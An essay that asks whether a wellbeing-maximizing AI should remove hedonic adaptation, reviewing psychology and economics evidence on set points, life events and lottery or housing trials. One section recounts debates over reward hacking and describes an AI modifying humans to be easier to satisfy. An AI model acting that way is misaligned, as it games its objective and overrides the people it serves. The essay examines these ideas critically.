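# Should an AI that maximizes wellbeing remove hedonic adaptation?

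## What hedonic adaptation is and why a wellbeing maximizer would want to remove it

Hedonic adaptation is the process by which the feeling that a lasting change produces weakens over time. The pleasure of a new sports car, for example, wears off while the owner still has it. The process weakens distress as well as delight, so *Hedonic Adaptation to Positive and Negative Experiences* (Lyubomirsky, 2011) lists a failed romance and a painful diagnosis alongside a new sports car and a job offer. Psychologists and economists have mostly studied adaptation as a fact about people, but it becomes a design question for a wellbeing maximizer, an AI system whose objective is to raise people's experienced wellbeing as far as possible. Much of the good that such a system did would fade within months or years, so it would have an obvious reason to remove adaptation. It is much less obvious whether that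 would repair a fault in human beings or break something they need.

Hedonic adaptation is the process by which a person's happiness tends to return toward a baseline, or set point. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, summarize classical theories as holding that this return is inevitable and that the baseline is mainly hereditary. The definition requires neither assumption; for example, a pay raise can stop feeling special within months even if genes don't fix the person's baseline. The return can also be incomplete. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* cites large panel studies, which survey the same people year after year, linking divorce, widowhood, unemployment and disability to lasting changes in well-being.

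Experienced wellbeing is how good or bad a person's moments feel, summed over time. Life satisfaction is the person's overall rating of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. A woman who takes a better job an hour further from home may rate her life an 8 instead of a 7 but spend ten more hours a week driving in a bad mood. People can also adapt in one measure without adapting in the other. Someone who moves in beside a main road may stop hearing the trucks, or may keep hearing them but stop counting them as a fault of the apartment. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* (Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues, 2022) makes roughly this distinction between a changed sensation and a changed judgment about a sensation that persists. An AI that maximizes experienced wellbeing gains only if the noise itself bothers the tenant less.

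Klausen and colleagues warn that people use "adaptation" both for the return of measured wellbeing to its baseline and for whatever causes that return. The causes can include dulled senses, rising aspirations, new priorities, coping strategies, and help from friends, so an AI probably couldn't remove adaptation by turning off a single mechanism.

### From color vision to the treadmill

The theory began in the study of vision. Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces how the psychologist Harry Helson developed an account of color vision from the 1930s onward, and how it spread to behavioral psychology and eventually economics. A person who walks indoors from bright sun sees badly for a while and then sees well. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, write that such adjustments let people see normally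 across light levels that differ by a factor of more than a million. Helson proposed that a stimulus feels neutral when it matches the average of the levels a person has met in the past, which he called the adaptation level, and that the response depends on the gap between the present stimulus and that average. If the stimulus stays constant, the average moves toward it and the gap closes.

In *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, Brickman and Campbell (1971) extended the idea of adaptation from sensations to whole lives and called it the hedonic treadmill. Their paper presented no new data on happiness. According to Klausen and colleagues, it relied on the assumption that the laws governing particular sensations also govern the enjoyment of money and prestige, so that people get used to a higher salary much as they get used to a brighter lamp. Klausen and colleagues think psychologists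 have stretched this analogy too far, because adjusting to a disability involves much that a retina cannot do. They seem right about the mechanism, but their objection does little to change how much wellbeing is lost as enjoyment fades, and a maximizer would start with that calculation.

Helson's plain average gives a fancy dinner last year the same weight as one last week. Frederick and Loewenstein set out a widely used alternative in which recent experience counts for more:

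AL(t) = a · X(t−1) + (1 − a) · AL(t−1)

Here X is the amount of some good thing, AL is the adaptation level, and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of adaptation. In the simplest case the feeling is just X minus AL. Their worked example takes *a* = 0.5 and could describe an encyclopedia salesman who has always sold three sets a day:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
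| Sales | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation level | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Feeling | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Five sales make Tuesday a good day, but the same number is disappointing on Friday because there were twelve on Wednesday. Sales stay at five through Sunday, and the disappointment halves each day.

Frederick and Loewenstein list several ways in which real feelings depart from the formula. Some pleasures need no favorable comparison (an average pizza still tastes good), which can be represented by adding a constant. Some feelings grow with exposure, such as dislike of a roommate. One extreme experience can outweigh years of ordinary ones. The memoirs of Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917 suggest that they felt poor for the rest of their lives. Expectations matter too, and prisoners often find the last days of a sentence the most frustrating,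 perhaps because they have already begun adapting to freedom.

### Getting used to something and going numb

Frederick and Loewenstein also distinguish two changes that weaken a feeling. A shift in adaptation level moves the point that feels neutral, while desensitization flattens the whole response. They give the example of a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. When he arrives he is miserable, and a nine-foot cell seems hardly better compared with the freedom he has lost. Once he is used to seven feet, he is less unhappy, and the larger cell seems well worth some effort. If he had become desensitized instead, he would also be less unhappy, but he would care even less about the extra two feet than he did on the first day. They write that people who are hardened or jaded in this way typically have no motivation to change anything.

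The desensitized prisoner has lost the gradient, the difference in feeling between better and worse situations. A gradient can guide choices at any baseline level of happiness, so in principle a very happy person might still be guided well by their feelings, while someone only moderately content might get no guidance from them at all.

The prisoner's case rests on a curve from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. On this curve, a small difference matters more near a person's reference point than far from it. Applied to gains, the same reasoning suggests a drawback to keeping pleasures fresh. Someone whose reference point never caught up with a new house would stay pleased with it, but a leaking roof would change little about how they felt. Kahneman and Tversky devised the curve for decisions under risk, not for moods, so this is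 little more than a reason to look for evidence.

### Four ways to tamper with fading

Talk of beating the treadmill conflates at least four interventions, partly because the vocabulary is muddled. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to end suffering, speaks of recalibrating the treadmill, but as *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project* points out, one recalibrates a set point and stops or slows a treadmill.

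Slowing the fading of gains keeps the car enjoyable for longer, and it doesn't require exotic technology. The same essay describes a model by the psychologists Sheldon, Boehm and Lyubomirsky in which continued appreciation and continued variety slow the fading. ISSEP's *Bored?* reviews laboratory research on whether people can slow it by thinking differently about what they already have, without taking a break or seeking anything new.

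Speeding recovery from losses changes only how people adapt to bad events. Someone who has lost a job feels gloomy for weeks instead of a year, although the job is still gone, and their enjoyment of the good things in their life fades as it did before.

Baseline raising lifts the level around which feelings vary without changing the variation. The car still thrills its owner and then bores him, but he is a point or two happier throughout.

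The most literal reading of "removing" adaptation is abolishing it. People would then continue to feel every lasting change, good or bad, as strongly as they did on the first day.

### The case for removal as a sum

Suppose that a change lifts a person's mood by *g* points and that the lift decays at a rate *k* per year. The formula above implies this shape, because in each period the adaptation level closes a fixed share of the remaining gap; in continuous time that is exponential decay. After *t* years the person still feels g·e^(−kt) of the original lift. Adding this up over all future time gives

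∫ g·e^(−kt) dt = g / k

in point-years, where one point-year is one extra point of happiness for one year. With a half-life of one year, *k* is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and a 2-point gain yields 2 / 0.69, or about 2.9 point-years. Nearly all of it arrives in the first five years. If the gain did not fade, it would yield 2 × 20 = 40 point-years over twenty years. On these numbers fading destroys about 93 percent of the possible value, and a maximizer could do as much good by preserving one gain as by supplying fourteen new ones.

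The argument is strong on its own terms, but the same reasoning supports keeping adaptation to losses. A 2-point loss with the same half-life reduces wellbeing by about 2.9 point-years, while one that never fades reduces it by 40 over twenty years. Removing all adaptation would therefore multiply the damage of every lasting misfortune by about fourteen, and a widow would feel the same in year twenty as she did in the first week. For a person who has one 2-point gain and one 2-point loss, the totals over twenty years are as follows.

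| Intervention | From the gain | From the loss | From the baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.9 | −2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Abolish adaptation altogether | +40 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow the fading of gains (half-life of five years) | +13.5 | −2.9 | 0 | +10.6 |
| Stop the fading of gains completely | +40 | −2.9 | 0 | +37.1 |
| Speed recovery from losses (half-life of three months) | +2.9 | −0.7 | 0 | +2.2 |
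| Raise the baseline by 2 points | +2.9 | −2.9 | +40 | +40 |

Removing hedonic adaptation entirely would not benefit this person. It would magnify whatever balance of good and bad a life already has, helping people whose lives go well and harming those whose lives go badly. A naive maximizer would therefore want to remove adaptation only to gains, and either leave adaptation to losses alone or speed it up.

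Speeding recovery adds little in the table only because the table assumes that the loss already fades within a year or two, which may be too optimistic. Frederick and Loewenstein report a proposal by Strahilevitz and Loewenstein that people adapt faster to improvements than to deteriorations, which would give losses the longer half-life. If the half-life of the loss were five years, the loss would total 13.5 point-years instead of 2.9, and faster recovery would be worth far more.

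A 2-point rise in the baseline gives a slightly higher sum than a gain that never fades. The owner's first week with the car differs from the tenth only with the higher baseline, but the sum doesn't reflect this.

All of this assumes that points are equal in size, that feelings add up, and that there is always room for more. The last assumption soon fails if gains never fade. Someone who gained 2 points every year and kept them would go from the bottom of a 0-to-10 scale to the top in five years, and good news could no longer raise their mood. If each gain instead faded with a one-year half-life, their mood would eventually average about 2.9 points above the baseline, leaving room for further gains.

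### Machines built to make people happy

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal for a machine of this kind in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). He wanted engineers to train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build the result into far more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behavior and unhappiness would discourage it. He warned against reducing those values to a single number such as average happiness, which might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, asked whether the system would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to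 control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, retells the dispute and finds some merit in Hibbard's side, but still treats badly specified goals as a real problem, citing reward hacking, in which a learning system exploits loopholes in the measure it is supposed to maximize.

Yudkowsky had also objected that "euphoride", an imaginary euphoric drug, would satisfy the machine's goal. Hibbard (2003) replied on a mailing list that an intelligent mind would come to equate happiness with family, freedom and a meaningful vocation, and would count drug addiction as unhappiness. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different mistake, which was that the AI would maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. Removing hedonic adaptation would be one such modification,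 and an AI could make it without misunderstanding what a smile is. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposed that an AI should judge outcomes at one time from the standpoint of humans at another, which could keep the contentment of altered people from counting as a reason to alter them. The issue is no longer only a thought experiment, because researchers now propose training language models to improve their users' wellbeing.

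### What fading might be for

The sums above leave out any benefits of adaptation. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that it protects the body, because persistent fear or stress can contribute to ulcers and circulatory disease, and that it keeps people sensitive to changes from their present situation. They add that when a bad state persists, that is a sign that nobody can change it, so fading distress frees people to work on things they can change.

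Removing hedonic adaptation might destroy three of its functions. People may learn from feelings that respond to the difference between what happened and what they expected. If so, a success that always felt new would keep reinforcing a lesson they had already learned. Adaptation may also motivate people, if they look for the next meal, friend or project partly because the last one is no longer enough. Finally, it may help people correct errors, because a feeling that has settled back toward its baseline can change again when something goes wrong. Delight that no event could reduce could keep a person from noticing a failing marriage or a bad investment.

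## Surveys that follow people through life events

The most famous evidence that happiness returns to a baseline comes from *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), in which Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 major lottery winners in Illinois with 22 controls and 29 people paralyzed in accidents, all from the same state. The winners had won at least $50,000 in the state lottery, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, and the accident victims, 11 paraplegic and 18 quadriplegic, were full-time patients at a rehabilitation institute. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also took less pleasure than the controls in mundane events.

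Psychologists came to remember Brickman's result as stronger than it was. The textbook chapter *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (Replication Index, 2026) recounts that Ed Diener, in an influential 1984 review, wrote that lottery winners were no happier than normal controls and quadriplegics no less happy. But the accident victims were clearly less happy, and Diener later helped to correct the record. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006), Diener, Lucas and Scollon calculated that the victims scored about 0.75 standard deviations below the controls (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread), which most psychologists would call a large difference. Brickman and his coauthors had stressed that the victims were happier than one might expect, since their average was above the middle of the scale. That is better evidence that onlookers misjudge the feelings of disabled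 people than that anyone adapted.

The result for the winners is also weak because the sample was small. With 22 people in each group, a study has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 0.85 standard deviations or more. The winners could have been a good deal happier than the controls without the interviews revealing it.

Larger groups would not have solved the main problem, which is that the researchers interviewed everyone only once. They had no measurement from before the wins or the accidents, so they could not show anyone returning to a baseline. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) suggests that people who suffer spinal injuries may have been happier than average beforehand, because extraverts, who tend to be happier, are more likely to take up the activities that cause such injuries. If so,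 the accidents reduced their happiness by more than the difference between the groups.

### Twins and the inherited baseline

Other psychologists looked for the baseline in people's genes. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more closely, researchers credit the extra resemblance to genes. Heritability is the share of the variation between people that genetic differences account for, and the simplest way to estimate it is to double the gap between the two correlations:

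h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

If happiness correlated at 0.40 among identical twins and 0.22 among fraternal twins, its heritability would be 0.36.

David Lykken and Auke Tellegen published the best-known estimate of the heritability of wellbeing, 80 percent, in 1996. As Luhmann and Intelisano explain, that figure applies only to the stable component of wellbeing, the part that persists from one measurement to the next, and Lykken and Tellegen expected the rest to be highly volatile. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* nevertheless credits them with concluding that adaptation is quick, complete and inevitable. Luhmann and Intelisano cite a meta-analysis in which stable influences account for 52 percent of the variation in life satisfaction and 42 percent of the variation in moods and emotions. Multiplying those shares by 0.80 gives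 about 0.42 and 0.34, close to the average heritability of 0.30 to 0.40 in newer studies. Heritability estimates run from zero to 0.35 for momentary feelings and from 0.70 to 0.95 for long-term levels.

The genes that influence wellbeing seem to be genes for temperament. *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 2008) describes a study of 973 twin pairs in which wellbeing shared all of its genetic variation with personality.

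The heritability of happiness doesn't show that a person's level is fixed, because it describes differences between people in a population. If everyone became 2 points happier, twins would resemble each other as much as before, and heritability would stay the same. Heritability also depends on how much people's circumstances vary. Among people who live in similar conditions, genes account for more of the differences in happiness, even if the genes have the same effect as elsewhere. Identical twins often differ in happiness, and Luhmann and Intelisano report a suggestion that, for this reason, a set point is better thought of as a range than as a single value.

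Temperament could also keep happiness steady indirectly, by influencing what happens to people. Bruce Headey and Alexander Wearing proposed that extraverts experience more good events, and people prone to worry and low mood experience more bad ones. On this view, some of the stability that seems to come from an internal set point comes from similar events recurring in a person's life. A wellbeing maximizer might then be able to raise someone's apparent baseline by changing which events they experience, without altering adaptation.

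### Asking the same people every year

In any panel survey, some respondents marry, lose a job or lose a spouse, and researchers can compare their answers from before and after the event. The German Socio-Economic Panel, which has run since 1984, asks about life satisfaction every year on a 0-to-10 scale. The most common answer is 8, and one standard deviation is about 1.8 points.

Clark and colleagues used twenty years of its West German data, with more than 130,000 yearly answers from people aged 16 to 60. They observed 2,107 marriages, 679 divorces and 2,106 entries into unemployment, along with 500 deaths of a spouse in a sample that ran up to age 80. For unemployment, they fitted this equation:

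LS(i,t) = a(i) + b·X(i,t) + θ0·U0(i,t) + θ1·U1(i,t) + … + θ5·U5(i,t) + e(i,t)

LS is the life satisfaction of person *i* in year *t*. The term a(i), called a fixed effect, captures whatever is permanently different about that person, such as a cheerful temperament. X contains income, health, age and other controls, and e is what remains unexplained. U0 equals 1 if the person has been out of work for less than a year and 0 otherwise, U1 does the same for one to two years, and so on up to U5, which covers five years or more. The θs should all be about equally negative if nobody adapts to unemployment, while the later ones should be indistinguishable from zero if people adapt completely.

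Clark and colleagues analyzed the other events the same way and used a similar equation for the years before each event. Their estimates below are in points on the 0-to-10 scale, with men first and women second.

| Event | Year before | First year | Third year | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.32 / +0.20 | +0.31 / +0.39 | +0.02 / −0.01 | −0.08 / −0.16 |
| Birth of a child | +0.10 / +0.20 | +0.06 / +0.18 | −0.16 / −0.20 | −0.06 / −0.05 |
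| Widowhood | −0.14 / −0.53 | −1.02 / −1.02 | −0.27 / 0.00 | +0.31 / +0.32 |
| Divorce | −0.49 / −0.02 | −0.07 / −0.05 | +0.21 / −0.05 | +0.56 / +0.30 |
| Layoff | −0.16 / −0.14 | −0.25 / −0.14 | +0.01 / +0.08 | +0.06 / 0.00 |
| Unemployment | −0.27 / −0.23 | −0.76 / −0.53 | −0.59 / −0.34 | −0.52 / −0.15 |

Marriage looks like a textbook case of the treadmill. The lift is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and by the third year it has vanished, even among people who stay married. The loss of a spouse hurts about three times as much at first and also fades within a few years. Unemployment is the exception. A man who is still out of work after four years is about as dissatisfied as he was in his first months without a job. Women seem to recover after four years, but that estimate rests on a few dozen answers. (The layoff row follows people who lost a job through dismissal or a plant closing,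 whether or not they found another one.)

These figures allow a rough check on the earlier case for removing adaptation, which used an invented gain of 2 points. Over five years, marriage gave women about 0.5 point-years of extra life satisfaction. It would have given them 1.9 if the first-year gain had lasted. A man who stayed unemployed for five years lost about 3.6. On these numbers, a maximizer would do more than twice as much good by immediately finding that man a job as by making a woman's first-year gain from marriage last, and it wouldn't have to change anyone's capacity to adapt. However, the figures measure life satisfaction rather than experienced wellbeing.

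The table's figures are also less certain than they look. In 2003 the same four researchers, Richard Lucas, Andrew Clark, Yannis Georgellis and Ed Diener, used the same German panel and found that widows took about eight years to recover, and not quite completely. In the 2008 analysis, most of the recovery happened within two years. The two analyses would therefore give very different estimates of how much misery faster recovery could spare a widow. Results for divorce vary too. Lucas's own study of the German data found partial adaptation, while a British study found that people ended up more satisfied than they had been before. Clark and colleagues say that differences in statistical technique may explain some of these discrepancies.

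### Unemployment, disability and moving house

In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. On average, people who lost their jobs only partly regained their former satisfaction, even after they found new work. This finding became well known, but Replication Index reports that it failed to replicate in studies with better controls. According to the newer research, satisfaction stays low while people are out of work and largely recovers when they find a job.

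That pattern is hard to reconcile with Helson's formula. Someone used to being unemployed would have a low adaptation level, so a new job should feel wonderful for a while, but the chapter finds no such temporary boost. It argues that people judge their lives more by actual conditions than by comparison with the recent past, and that unemployment hurts mainly through lost income. The second claim is doubtful. The chapter relies on people's satisfaction with their income, which a worried jobless person might rate lower for many reasons. Clark and colleagues held household income constant and still found a drop of three-quarters of a point among men.

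The evidence on disability more directly contradicts what people commonly remember of the 1978 study. Lucas used a German and a British national panel to follow people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Their satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and recovered very little. Diener and colleagues report that people with a certified disability of 100 percent ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their own earlier level, which would be about 2 points on the German scale.

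Many of these people were old, however, and Replication Index notes that their disability may have been part of a decline that ended in death. Someone whose health is still getting worse has nothing stable to adapt to. The chapter therefore puts more weight on a 2014 study by Kathleen Bogart, who found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied than people who acquired one later. Being born with the disability mattered more than how long a person had lived with it. If people adapted slowly, the opposite should be true, since decades of practice ought to close the gap. Perhaps people who grow up with a disability form their ambitions around it, while others have to give up ambitions they already hold.

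Whether people seem to adapt to a new home depends on what the survey asks. Nakazato and Schimmack tracked Germans from five years before a move to five years after it. Satisfaction with housing rose sharply and stayed above its level in the old home, but life satisfaction hardly changed. The movers still appreciated their new homes, but apparently didn't think of them when an interviewer asked about life as a whole. An AI that tracked only life satisfaction would conclude that the move had been wasted, and might try to reverse an adaptation that had not occurred.

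Income is harder to study this way, because a raise usually comes with a promotion, a new employer or longer hours. In 1971, Bernard van Praag found that the more people had earned in the past, the higher an income had to be for them to call it "good" or "sufficient". *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (Dignum, Geerlofs and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a long dispute over whether rising incomes make whole countries happier. Richer people report higher wellbeing than poorer people at any one time, but average wellbeing has often failed to rise with average income. One explanation is that people get used to money. Another is that they compare themselves with neighbors who are also getting richer, and preventing hedonic adaptation wouldn't stop that.

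### Moods and judgments

Most panel results concern life satisfaction, and moods can respond differently. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined longitudinal data from 188 publications, covering 65,911 people in 313 samples, on four family events and four work events. Most of the events affected life satisfaction and similar judgments more strongly and consistently than they affected feelings. If that holds generally, the table above overstates how much most events change experienced wellbeing, and a wellbeing maximizer has less to gain from managing how people adapt to them.

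Asselmann and Specht (2023), in *Dramatic effects but fast adaptation*, used the German panel to track happiness, sadness, anxiety and anger, as well as life satisfaction, around the death of a partner (989 people) or a child (276 people). They found that these deaths had dramatic effects but that people adapted fast. However, yearly questions about emotions miss most of what happens between interviews, including the bad mornings that a grieving parent might have for decades.

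### Five revisions to the treadmill

By 2006 the panel results had led Diener and colleagues to keep the treadmill theory but change five parts of it. They argued that most people are happy most of the time, rather than returning to a neutral state as Brickman and Campbell had assumed. In one review, pleasant feelings outweighed unpleasant ones in about three-quarters of the samples, and the pattern held among the Amish, the Maasai and the Inughuit of Greenland. The adaptation formula therefore needs the added constant that Frederick and Loewenstein allowed for.

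Their second revision was that people have different set points, partly because of inborn temperament, and the third was that one person can have several. In an Australian panel, negative feelings were more stable than positive ones, with correlations over eight years of 0.48 and 0.23 respectively. Changes in satisfaction with work and with marriage correlated at 0.48, so they shared less than a quarter of their variation. A system designed to raise a person's baseline would therefore have to choose which one to raise, and increasing positive feelings might not reduce negative ones.

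The fourth revision, that set points can change, was the most controversial. Frank Fujita and Diener compared Germans' average satisfaction in the first five years of a 17-year period with their average in the last five. About 24 percent had changed significantly, and 9 percent had moved by roughly two standard deviations or more. Most people stay near a personal level for a long time, but a single event, a slow change in health, or a series of smaller changes could have moved the minority.

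Finally, Diener and colleagues argued that people differ in how they adapt to the same event. Lucas and his coauthors had found that the average German returned to baseline after marrying, but the changes varied almost as much between people as baseline satisfaction did. Some people stayed happier for years, while others became less happy and remained so. An average return to baseline therefore doesn't show that individuals adapted. If five people end up a point happier after marriage and five end up a point less happy, the average change is zero, just as it would be if all ten had adapted.

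Mancini, Bonanno and Clark (2011) used a statistical method to sort people by how their satisfaction changed over time. Four typical paths fitted the data best for bereavement and for marriage, and three for divorce. In the marriage data that Diener and colleagues describe, people who had been less satisfied beforehand gained more in the long run, possibly because satisfied people already had plenty of company and support. To prolong the benefits of marriage, an AI might accomplish more by working out why some couples keep them than by changing a mechanism that everyone supposedly shares.

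### Do gains fade faster than losses?

Strahilevitz and Loewenstein proposed that the effects of gains fade faster than those of losses. This adaptation asymmetry is commonly assumed, and some evidence fits it. Luhmann and Intelisano observe that the events that appear to have lasting effects, such as unemployment, widowhood and disability, are ones most people would call undesirable. PsyBlog's *This Is How Long Sadness Lasts After A Major Life Event* reports research by Nathan Kettlewell and colleagues in which people took about four years to recover from the worst events, including bereavement, health problems and large financial losses. The lift from marriage, childbirth or a major financial gain typically lasted two years.

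But the effects of the worst events may last longer in surveys mainly because they start out larger. A large effect takes longer to disappear than a small one, even if both fade at the same rate. Suppose that every feeling has a half-life of one year and that surveys cannot detect effects smaller than 0.1 points. A loss of 1 point would then be detectable for about 3.3 years, and a gain of 0.35 points for about 1.8. Those starting sizes are close to the German estimates for widowhood and marriage, and the durations are not far from Kettlewell's figures of four and two years.

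Comparing the share of each effect that survives avoids this problem. In the German data, widows in their second year still felt 31 percent of the first year's drop, and widowers 20 percent. Newly married women kept 46 percent of their first-year lift in the second year, and newly married men 38 percent. If anything, the loss faded faster than the gain. The estimates are too imprecise, especially for the 123 widowers, to establish that losses fade faster, but they don't support the common claim that gains do.

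Divorce, the usual counterexample, is a poor one because people's apparently quick recovery may reflect relief from a miserable marriage rather than fast adaptation to its loss. Men's satisfaction was already down by almost half a point in the year before the divorce, and the drop had nearly gone by the first year after it. For many couples, the divorce probably ends the bad event instead of starting it.

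Luhmann and colleagues' meta-analysis is the broadest test of the claim, and it found that the differences between events did not depend on whether people considered the events desirable. In the panels, people adapt little to unemployment, and perhaps little to serious disability, while marriage, childbirth, layoff and widowhood all lose most of their effect. One plausible reason is that unemployment and disability keep causing new problems, such as another rejection letter or another building without a ramp. That cannot be the whole explanation, because widows also face continuing difficulties, such as coming home to an empty house, and they usually recover.

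A blanket policy of slowing adaptation to gains and speeding up adaptation to losses would therefore be a crude way to maximize wellbeing. The largest lasting losses are concentrated in unemployment and disability, conditions that jobs, treatment and better buildings can also improve. The survey curves don't show whether slow adaptation to losses had an evolutionary function.

### Selection, anticipation and dropout

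Life events don't happen at random. Happier people are more likely to marry, and unhappier people are more likely to lose their jobs. The fixed effect in the equation removes permanent differences between people, but not changes that begin before the event. If a man becomes depressed in March and loses his job in June, the data will make it look as if unemployment made him miserable.

One remedy is to compare people who go through an event with similar people who do not. *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* used matched controls and found that five measures, including life satisfaction, self-esteem and meaning in life, stayed fairly stable over the year of the study. But researchers can match people only on characteristics they have measured, and an interviewer seldom knows that a marriage was in trouble or that a factory was about to close.

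People also react before the event. Men who were going to lose their jobs reported lower satisfaction up to four years ahead, and women's satisfaction fell by half a point in the year before a husband died, presumably because many of the husbands were already ill. The choice of starting point can therefore make adaptation appear or disappear. German men were 0.31 points more satisfied in their first year of marriage than in their ordinary single years, but they were already up 0.32 points in the year before the wedding. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate regressions, but a study that began at the engagement would miss the whole gain.

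Yearly interviews also make adaptation harder to measure. One widow may be interviewed two weeks after the funeral and another after eleven months, and both count as being in their first year. *Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) compared events dated to within twelve months with events dated to within three. The more precise dates showed adaptation more clearly, particularly after negative events. Coarse dating tends to understate the initial shock, and therefore how much of it people overcome.

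Some people also drop out of the panel, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they can only guess how those people adapted. If the most distressed widows were the most likely to drop out, the remaining ones would make recovery look more common than it is. The marriage curve, by design, follows couples only while they stay married, so people leave it when their marriages end. The long-term estimates for unemployment depend on only 70 yearly answers from men and 33 from women who had been out of work for five years or more.

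Even perfect measurements of satisfaction over time would not show why it changes. VoxEU's *Adaptation to life events* gives the example of someone who gets better at using a wheelchair, which could count as adapting to the disability or as acquiring a skill. Satisfaction rises either way. Good events raise the same doubt, since parents may be less satisfied when a child is two because they have grown used to being parents, or because two-year-olds are exhausting. An AI that prevented adaptation would keep the parents' joy from wearing off if they had grown used to parenthood, but would leave them just as tired if the child was exhausting them. People's feelings may also stay the same while what they mean by an 8 on the satisfaction scale changes. Lotteries and randomly assigned cash grants avoid the problem of selection, at least for money, because chance decides who receives it.

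## Lottery wins, cash grants and the reliability of happiness scores

In autumn 2016, the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 people who had played one of two Swedish lotteries between 1994 and 2011. Just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor, roughly $230,000. Like the 1978 comparison of 22 winners, the study surveyed people only once, but it was much larger and compared large winners with other players who had won little or nothing. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, the large winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference persisted more than ten years after the win.

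Most winners still had a significant part of the money after ten years, and many had cut their working hours. Their circumstances had therefore changed permanently, and their satisfaction had not fallen back to its earlier level. The prize had the strongest effect on satisfaction with personal finances and did not change how people felt about their health, friends or family.

### A dry floor in a slum

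A house is a steadier gain than a fortune, because the owner cannot spend it on something new each year. The charity TECHO builds 18-square-meter cabins for families in Latin American slums, with insulated walls, a tin roof and a raised floor, but no kitchen, bathroom or plumbing. It could not build for everyone at once, so it held lotteries. *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) followed 2,373 eligible households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, 57 percent of which won the offer of a house. TECHO built in two phases, but interviewers returned to both groups at the same time, when one group had owned their houses for 16 months on average and the other for 24.

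In the control group, 53 percent of respondents were satisfied with their family's quality of life. The offer of a house raised that share by 20 percentage points after 16 months but by only 8 points after 24 months, so 60 percent of the gain had disappeared. Frederick and Loewenstein had suggested that people may not adapt to changes in basic necessities, but these families apparently did adapt, though not completely.

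How quickly the gain faded is less certain. It fell from 20 points to 8 in eight months, or about 11 percent a month. The gain in the share of satisfied families cannot have shrunk at a constant rate since they moved in, because it would have started at 125 points. Only 47 percent of the control group were dissatisfied, so the gain could not have exceeded 47 points. The published version of *The Half-Life of Happiness* uses a more elaborate model to estimate a decay rate of 20 percent a month, and forecasts that the whole gain would vanish by 28 months, which is beyond the period the data cover.

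The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because chance decided which families within a settlement received a house, but not which settlements came first. Galiani and colleagues reduced this concern by checking that satisfaction, income and schooling were similar in both sets of settlements before building began. But the gain fell more in the country where less time had passed. It fell from 22 points to 8 in Mexico, where the gap between the groups was five months, and from 13 to 6 in Uruguay, where the gap was ten months. Only the Mexican decline was statistically significant on its own, so this difference between the countries could easily be noise.

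The houses had mostly held up. Interviewers inspected the rooms and found that the advantage in good floors was 18 points in the newer houses and 17 in the older ones. For roofs it was 17 and 15. Yet the gain in satisfaction with the roof was 29 points among families with newer houses and 17 among those with older ones. The advantage in space did shrink, from about a quarter of a room more than the control group to almost nothing. Even so, people seem to have become less pleased with roofs that were nearly as good as before. Either the pleasure had faded or they had begun to expect more from a roof before calling themselves satisfied.

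### Two cash trials with opposite results

The research organization OpenResearch randomly assigned 1,000 low-income Americans to receive $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month. The larger payments equaled about 40 percent of average household income before the trial. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the first year the $1,000 group was more satisfied with life than the $50 group and had a better balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. In the second year the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant, and by the end they were slightly negative, though indistinguishable from zero. Stress and mental health followed the same pattern. *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), a paper on the same trial, rules out even very small improvements in mental health by the second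 year.

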